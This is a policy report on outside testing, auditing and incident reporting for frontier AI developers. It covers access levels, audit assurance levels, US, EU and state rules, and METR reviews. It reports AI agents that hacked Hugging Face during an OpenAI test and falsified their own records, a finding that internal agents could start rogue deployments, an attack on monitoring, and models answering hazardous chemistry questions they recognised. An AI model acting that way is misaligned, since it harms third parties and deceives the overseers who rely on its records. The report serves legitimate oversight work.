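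FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described DualChem, an October 2026 chemistry benchmark of 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The data company Scale AI developed it with the US government's testing centre and ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models typically got half the answers right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Models that recognised a question as potentially harmful still answered it in most cases, and weighing up the risk and benefit made no visible difference to whether they answered. Many models could therefore satisfy a clause requiring them to "identify dual-use requests" and still answer those requests. A standards drafter needs to ask for separate measurements of recognition and refusal.

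The results don't show why the models answered. A developer may have decided that chemistry students' needs outweigh the risk, or perhaps nobody there considered the question. A test also can't show who approved the safeguards or how many staff watch for misuse, so the committee still needs the company's records.

Scale kept the questions unpublished because models learn widely distributed tests and then score well without being more capable. Test questions printed in a standard would become unreliable for the same reason, so it is safer for the standard to specify how to write, protect and score a test.

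After release, anyone with an account can test the product that people use, without asking the developer's permission. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of such tests. The public version's guardrails can hide what the model could do without them, and limits on the number of queries may leave too few results for sound statistics. Any dangerous capability also comes to light too late to affect the release decision. Testing before release avoids these problems but usually needs the developer's consent.

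### What the institutes have agreed with developers

The American centre, now called CAISI, signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, when it was the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

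The centre later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. NIST gave no breakdown by company or type of test, so outsiders can't tell how many took place before a release or led a developer to change anything.

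Developers often give the centre model versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, experts from other agencies can take part through a group called TRAINS, whose members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

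OpenAI and Anthropic have also shared details of their safeguards with the American centre and the UK's AI Security Institute, including several versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies also described known vulnerabilities and how the safeguards work. Evaluators sometimes had little time to use such access. The UK institute and Apollo, a research organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

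The American agreements are voluntary. Developers don't have to sign them, and the agreements don't require them to hand over a particular model or wait for the results before releasing it. A list of completed tests therefore doesn't show which requests developers refused. A standards body that talks to an institute should ask which models the institute requested but did not get, how long each request took, and whether it received the version it wanted.

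It is also unclear how test results reach NIST's guidelines. In its 2024 announcement, NIST said it expected the evaluations to further its work on AI. In May 2026 it described the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing, joint research and developing best practices. Neither announcement sets out a procedure for turning a finding into guidance. Staff probably share much of what they learn directly, since the people who run the tests work in the same agency as those who draft its advice on benchmarks. But a committee outside NIST can't trace a recommendation to the evaluations behind it, and the centre had stopped publishing research by November 2026.

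The centre has published some of its work, including a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine widely used public benchmarks, so outsiders can examine the method. TRAINS has not disclosed which benchmarks it uses. NIST could note beside each recommendation how many evaluations support it and whether evaluators from other institutes found the same. This would help drafters without exposing any company.

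### Three levels of access

Giving an evaluator access to a model could mean allowing a week of typing questions or a month of examining the model's inner workings. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels to make that word more precise. Each level combines access to the model, documents about it, and time.

With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes the reasoning it writes first. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. It can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each fragment of text, and fine-tuning, or further training on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, evaluators can see and change the model's internal activity and use gradients, which show how each part of the model affects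 its output.

Log-probabilities help most with rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. The evaluator can instead add up the log-probabilities for each fragment of that answer to calculate its likelihood without waiting for it to appear. This works only for answers the evaluator thinks to check.

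| | AL1 | AL2, in addition to AL1 | AL3, in addition to AL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including snapshots from training, versions without safety training, and the option to turn filters off | Grey-box: log-probabilities, filter responses, control over how the model picks its words, fine-tuning | White-box: internal activity and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters |
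| Documents | System prompt, intended behaviour, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Full description of internal test methods, settings used in deployment, tool configurations | Full test reports and transcripts, detailed make-up of the training data, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
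| What an evaluator can conclude | Whether there are obvious vulnerabilities; basic assurance only | More reliable estimates of what the model can do and how its safeguards fail | Probably the most accurate estimate, including of abilities that questioning alone would miss |
| Security cost | Lowest, though a malicious evaluator could misuse a version without safety training | Log-probabilities can reveal the model's size and design; records of successful attacks could leak | Highest: an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model; a leak could expose training methods |
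| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

The three levels are meant to match the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Reaching the first or second level doesn't guarantee compliance, and the code's wording leaves room for disagreement about which level a given model needs.

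The levels are least convincing in their treatment of time. AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum, although the paper describes AL2 as offering a longer period. The paper also says evaluators at AL1 lack the time to design their own tests, even though the code's 20 business days are meant partly to allow this. AL1 doesn't match what developers do, either. Outside evaluators had only about a week with two of Anthropic's 2025 models, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given more than 20 business days. (xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had, but named no evaluators.) A drafter can use the 20 days as a target, but not as evidence of common practice.

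The case for deeper access is stronger for AL2 than for AL3. OpenAI has at times let outsiders fine-tune models and see log-probabilities, so parts of AL2 have precedents, and the paper considers all of AL2 feasible for developers. The evidence for white-box testing comes from models that anyone can download, and no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed frontier model when the paper came out. To address the security risks, the paper proposes keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and logging what they do. Other industries use similar controls, but nobody has measured how well they would protect a frontier model from a determined evaluator.

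Giving evaluators more model access, documents or time can't fully make up for a shortage of the other two. Black-box testers may miss a hidden trigger in a model even if they have read the whole training set, and evaluators with only a week are unlikely to get through a large pile of documents. A committee should therefore record all three separately, because "AL2" alone might not show that a test lasted only four days.

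### The EU's search for access

The European Commission had much less access than the two institutes in spring 2026. In May OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with advanced hacking skills, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission welcomed the offer but had not decided whether the AI Office, the cybersecurity agency ENISA or its own digital department would use the model.

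The Commission's talks with Anthropic about Mythos, another model with such skills, had not reached that stage. After four or five meetings, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was too early to speculate about access. He avoided the question of whether the Commission had requested access, so Anthropic had not necessarily refused it. The Decoder reported that Britain's institute had already tested Mythos directly.

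Regnier also gave no details of how the Commission would protect a model in its care. A developer could reasonably object to handing over a powerful hacking tool without knowing how it would be secured. Any standards body that wants to test models itself should expect the same objection, and would do better to arrange a secure facility before asking for access.

Since August the Commission has been able to order access if a developer's written answers are insufficient, so it no longer depends on such offers. By September it was building its own secure test environments. The Commission is less certain to get access before release, because how far the AI Act covers internal testing is disputed.

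### The unpublished American framework

The United States has a second route to testing before release, besides the centre's agreements. In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design, with developers, a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified process for measuring their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government will choose together.

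*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The American maximum of 30 calendar days is about 21 working days, close to the EU code's example of an appropriate minimum.

NIST has a small part in this. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* listed it among the agencies building the benchmark, but the order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge and has them consult the commerce secretary through NIST. NIST, the government's main writer of AI guidance, could therefore see less of this testing than the security agencies do. It also couldn't cite a classified benchmark in a public standard.

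The White House said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present.

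What outsiders know of the contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited. By their account:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either.
- It leaves out open models.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees may use them and detailed logs of who does.
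- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. The results would then apply to what people use, but companies would have less time to fix any problems.

#### Objections and replies

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies outside the meeting may decline to submit a model because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised a letter that 28 groups from the left and right signed on 9 September. The groups argued that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and disadvantage small and open-source labs. They also argued that Congress needs to see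 the framework while it works on AI legislation. They accepted that the government may have good reasons to withhold some parts of the framework, but not the standards, structure and requirements of the review.

Critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime". The order rules out any mandatory licence, but the government can put pressure on developers in other ways. Forlini reported that in June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute feared that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over autonomous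 weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

The White House has said little in reply. An official told Axios that even if things are unclassified, that does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* also reported the White House's argument that national security tests may contain classified information. This is a fair reason to keep the benchmark secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the framework, which the order does not classify. It also doesn't explain why the public can't know how long a review lasts or who conducts it.

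*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), by the non-profit Protect Democracy, reports that the group went to court on 1 September to speed up its Freedom of Information Act requests for the records. The group wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It asked for the unclassified material by 30 September. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Later that month the president and six companies signed a separate voluntary accord on controls and auditors, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a turn towards lighter regulation.

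A standards committee can quote the executive order, but it should attribute the rest of what is known about the framework to press reports. It could also ask participating developers for records showing, for example, how many days a review took, which version they submitted and whether they changed anything before release. If nondisclosure terms prevent them from answering, the committee can still ask which terms those are.

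## Reviews and audits inside the company

Outsiders have started to gain access to developers' records and staff to find out what they can't learn from model tests. In some cases they review a risk report the company wrote, and in others they look at the company as a whole.

### A pilot at four companies

METR planned to assess each developer as a whole for the risk of losing control of its AI systems, and then combine the results into public reports on the industry, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot that followed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The procedure had five steps:

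1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning they write before an answer.
2. Each company supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose.
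5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a near-final draft a week before publication.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies' comments in the final week led only to small corrections and some added information. METR also drew on a separate exercise in which an embedded evaluator had attacked Anthropic's monitoring. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Overall, METR found that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it highly robust.

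METR admits several compromises in its pilot. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved any of its non-public information for the report. It could also redact or anonymise any non-public fact about itself. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report does not mark the removal of some interesting supporting details. METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and says this affected the pilot's design and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

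Because companies could leave silently, readers know that four finished but not whether others had started. If a company with poor monitoring had joined and then left, the report would have looked much the same, and the industry's practices would have seemed better than they were.

METR stands by its conclusions, and its test for redactions is reasonable for a report about risk. But someone drafting a monitoring standard might need details that make no difference to the overall level of risk, such as how many alerts one person handles in a shift. The private reports may therefore be more useful to a standards committee than the public one, and the committee can ask each company for the paragraph on monitoring. METR wants clearer standards in future assessments for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public, and a standards body could write them.

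### Reviewing a developer's own argument

METR's reviews of risk reports start from the developer's own text. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether the evidence supported this claim.

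Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its stress-testing team, sample data from earlier assessments, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. METR then asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews with key staff, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

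Near the start, METR also asked Anthropic to confirm, in an "assurance checklist", the assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. Any standards body could use such a checklist. A company takes more responsibility for a specific statement it confirms in writing than for one it lets a reviewer assume.

METR rated 16 claims on the clarity of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning and how far it agreed with them. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. A mild final review can therefore mean that a company was careful from the start or that it fixed its mistakes in time. Someone studying a company's practices should also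 ask for the earlier list of issues.

The next review was less favourable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) published two versions of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May, the second to cover changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Even after considering those changes, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. METR was evidently willing to publicly criticise a company whose cooperation it needs.

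### What makes it an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous check by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

METR's reviews had no such standard, so METR could say that Anthropic's reasoning was weak, but not that Anthropic had broken a rule about what the reasoning must cover. An auditor can also investigate matters the developer's report omits, so a company with a persuasive risk report could fail an audit if its staff had skipped a required test. In the four-company pilot, METR went beyond the developers' own arguments, but the pilot was not an audit either, because METR did not measure the companies against a standard. METR says it did not design the pilot to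 provide robust accountability.

An audit should cover the whole company, because checking one part can give a false picture of the rest. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its public product well but leaves its stored model weights exposed. A thief could then run the model without the product's safeguards. They want auditors to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, including who makes decisions and what incentives they face. Knowing who wrote a document and why also helps the auditor decide how much to trust it.

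Auditors need a standard to check against, but a standards body wants evidence from audits before it writes one. The first audits can check a developer against its own published safety framework, since Brundage and colleagues count a company's stated policies among the things to audit against. These audits would show which commitments staff keep and which they ignore, and the standards body could use the findings to write more demanding clauses.

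### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. These levels do not line up by number with Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3. For example, auditors first receive log-probabilities at AL2, but at AAL-1 they already receive the scores from which log-probabilities are calculated.

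| Level | What the auditor checks | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, through queries to several versions with filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of the company's statements; that its documents match what staff do | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
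| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, with some view of their internals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments; repeats of some company tests | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | At least months; about $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, with full access to the models; major decisions as they happen; accounts of how the company uses its computing power | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
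| AAL-4, very high | All this plus the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Very little, such as that well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 |

Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch deliberate fraud. At AAL-2, they can also find negligence and selective reporting of test results. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where even a well-resourced developer might try to cheat, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

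The cost figures are loose estimates, and the dates depended on investment that may not have happened. The date for AAL-2 has passed, but that doesn't mean anyone has completed such an audit, so a committee told that "AAL-2 is feasible" should ask for an example. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo, which could benefit from more demand for audits. The case for more auditing therefore calls for some caution, although the paper acknowledges that the top two levels are not yet achievable.

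An audit's conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks, because the developer may change a filter, connect a new tool or replace the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring the public system automatically. Auditors should state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion should lapse when those conditions change. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

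### One claim checked at two levels

Suppose a developer says that "every release was tested against our framework". The table applies the general descriptions of AAL-1 and AAL-2 to this claim to show what an auditor might inspect.

| Part of the claim | Under AAL-1 | Under AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as "every release" | Accepts the company's list and examines one system | Compares the list with computing records and asks about versions for particular customers or internal use |
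| What the framework required | Reads the framework and the test report for that system | Also reads release checklists and any record of an exception |
| Whether staff ran the tests | Accepts a written statement, and runs separate tests on the system | Inspects a sample of test logs and repeats some of the tests |
| Whether they tested the released version | Accepts the company's version labels | Compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models |
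| Whether a bad result could have stopped the release | Asks key staff how decisions are supposed to work | Reads decision records and asks staff in several departments about actual cases |
| What the auditor could conclude | For this system, the documents show no glaring gap between framework and tests | For the sampled releases, the company ran the required tests before it decided |

Neither an AAL-1 nor an AAL-2 conclusion covers "every release". At AAL-1, the auditor has looked at one system and still doesn't know whether the company's practice matches its documents. At AAL-2, the auditor knows far more about the sample, but the sample may miss the exceptions.

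If the developer made 40 releases in a year and skipped the tests for two of them, an auditor who picks ten at random has about a 56 per cent chance of missing both (30/40 × 29/39). To bring that chance below 5 per cent, the auditor would have to examine 31 of the 40. It takes less work to check the dates of the last test result and the release decision for all 40, and then examine ten in depth. A standard could require this combination without naming an assurance level.

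Since a developer can promise very little in its framework, an auditor who reports that it complied should quote the sentence it complied with.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The developer usually controls access, so an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms even if the developer isn't paying. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens to use them. METR made compromises in its pilot because it needed a working relationship with developers. Paid auditors face the same pressure and may also lose the next contract if the client dislikes the report.

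Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods, during which someone who has left a developer may not audit it, and someone who has left an audit firm may not join a company they audited. These safeguards increase with the assurance level:

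- At AAL-1, the auditor makes the usual disclosures about conflicts of interest.
- At AAL-2, there are cooling-off periods, the terms of engagement are disclosed, and auditors should not depend too heavily on one client.
- At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay.

The paper leaves open who else would pay and calls for urgent work on alternatives. Long cooling-off periods would also shrink an already small pool of qualified auditors. A committee could vary the period by role, with a longer one for the lead auditor than for a specialist who helps with a single biology test.

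Auditors also need oversight, and Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would be useful to people writing standards because it could compare how different auditors had interpreted the same clause. But it could become another committee that frontier developers dominate if they supplied most of its experts.

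Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which addresses their independence. If an evaluator claims to follow it, a standards body should ask how the evaluator applied it in a particular engagement, because an organisation with a good general policy may still make exceptions for a developer close to a release.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by making audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The thresholds for computing power and revenue are the same as California's.

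The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. However, the audit provisions contain no cooling-off period. A developer can also choose a different auditor each year, so an auditor may still worry about losing the work.

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible protections against leaks, but they could leave an auditor with too few notes to show a second auditor how it reached its conclusion.

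The audit under Illinois's AI safety law covers compliance with only "this Section" of the statute, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in the next section. The auditor can still examine how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must describe this, but a standards body shouldn't assume that the audit checks every report to the state.

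The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. One skipped test among 40 releases might not change the overall verdict, though it could appear as a deviation. The auditor must also explain in the report its methods and the kind of information it reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the state agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. Any unredacted report or working papers they receive are exempt from freedom of information requests.

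Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million and then up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These sums are small for the largest developers, so a published finding that a company ignored its own framework might hurt it more than a fine.

#### Auditing without an agreed standard

Critics attacked the bill for asking auditors to make judgements without an agreed standard. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that one critic said in committee that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators then used suggestions from the state's emergency agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans to add rules on who may audit and what the audit must include. They also moved the effective deadline from 2027 to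 2028. The trade group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

This is a fair description of the problem, but a weak argument for having no audits. Even without a national standard, an auditor can check whether a developer published its framework, ran the tests it promised and recorded its decisions. It is much harder to judge consistently whether the safeguards were adequate. Under the final text, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Those general standards don't specify how many releases to sample or what counts as a material deviation in a biology test. If a standards body published usable rules on these points before 2028, Illinois auditors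 could adopt them.

### California's voluntary scheme

Audits of AI developers are voluntary under California's SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that the agency recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks. They may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

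Older descriptions of the bill could lead a committee to send its comments to an AI Standards and Safety Commission that the law did not create. An analysis for the California State Assembly concerned a version of the bill that included the commission, and the summary on GovBuddy's page still mentions it, although the enacted text below the summary does not.

The law helps standards bodies mainly before any audit takes place, because the agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency then reports the groups' findings to the Legislature. Engineers may talk more about feasible methods than about their employers' mistakes, but a drafter could learn from their disagreements which practices are not yet settled. Each recognised organisation must also submit an annual report summarising its standards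 and methods. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

AB 1405 regulates auditors rather than developers. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. Registered auditors may not retaliate against employees for specified kinds of whistleblowing. Certain accountants are exempt from some requirements.

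The rules on changing jobs became looser as the bill progressed. Earlier versions barred auditors from accepting a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company they had worked for in the previous 12 months. According to the CalMatters summary, the final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, and generally bans interests or relationships that would impair their independence. The agency might still object under the general rule to an auditor who left the developer last month, but the fixed period would have been easier to check because it required only two dates.

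### Federal measures, and what each one offers

Six companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. A standards committee can cite the accord when it asks each company which outside auditor it has appointed, which criteria the auditor will apply and what it will publish. The signatures alone are not evidence that any audit has taken place. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, creates no duty unless it becomes law, so a committee can't count on audits under it.

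| Measure | What it requires | Main date | What a standards body gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | From 2028 | Redacted reports on compliance, internal controls and audit methods |
| California SB 813 | State criteria for verification organisations; no duty on developers to use one | Criteria by January 2028 | Working-group findings and summaries of auditors' methods |
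| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors and rules on their conduct | From 2029 | A public list of auditors and a channel for complaints |
| White House accord | Nothing that is legally compulsory | Signed September 2026 | Grounds for putting questions to six named companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing while it is a bill | None yet | No evidence so far |

A federal law could change how much audit information becomes public under the Illinois General Assembly's Act. Section 17 lets a developer comply through federal rules that the state agency has designated, provided those rules include independent audits with requirements at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. The conditions do not explicitly require the federal rules to make the audit report public. If Congress required strict but confidential audits, auditors might learn as much as under the Illinois Act while standards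 bodies saw less of the findings. A standards body that comments on a federal bill should therefore ask for a published account of the auditor's methods and any material deviations.

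## Incident reports and accounts from staff

A failure, unlike an audit, gives a company no chance to prepare for scrutiny. When a test goes wrong, investigators have to establish which controls were in place that day, which ones staff had skipped, who saw the first warning and whether that person could stop the work. A questionnaire would seldom reveal this, partly because managers may not know it themselves until something fails.

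Reported failures are a skewed sample of all failures. Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it, so a company with good monitoring may report more incidents than a careless one. A standards body can learn a lot about how controls work from the reports, but it shouldn't rank companies by the number of reports.

### Reporting, sharing and whistleblowing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that meets set criteria, and is usually required by law. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, often before anything has gone wrong. The Forum thinks near misses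 belong in voluntary sharing, because overly broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to spot and discourage companies from passing on early warnings.

The Forum's member firms would themselves have to file reports, so they benefit from narrow definitions. Their argument about volume is reasonable, but accepting it would leave each company to decide which of its failures were only near misses.

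In March 2025 the members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements, but describes none of them. It is still exploring how to share information with governments, so a standards body can't count on seeing any of it.

The Forum's brief does not cover whistleblowing, in which a person discloses, often without permission, a danger or a breach of the law that their employer has kept quiet about. Whistleblowing can reveal facts that a company would never report or share, but the whistleblower takes most of the risk.

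### Who disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's staff traced a 19 July alert to their own agents, and on 20 July they connected the two cases and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) informed the public on 21 July. On 29 July it added that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were helping to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August.

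OpenAI quickly disclosed its part once it knew. But Hugging Face had already published, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have disclosed if the victim had noticed nothing.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR and OpenAI agreed on 29 July on seven questions for the outside investigation. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

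OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start as 7 July, and nearly all the material METR reviewed dates from then on. The scope excluded the subjects that someone drafting a testing standard would most want to know about: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

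Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher did the work. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back twice.

| Visit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more; the full set of agents' messages arrived late on the last day | METR reported that it could not draw confident conclusions |
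| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time and interviews | METR found that they covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of them duplicates | METR had just over 90 per cent of the activity on the agents' main message board, and found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records |

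If METR had published after the two planned days, it would have missed the falsified records. It found the gap in its material by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. During the August 5–6 visit, 15 of the 100 concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30 per cent. With the final set, METR linked 99 of 100 messages to an agent, though a few of the links were only probable. Any investigator given a selection of records can run the same kind of check.

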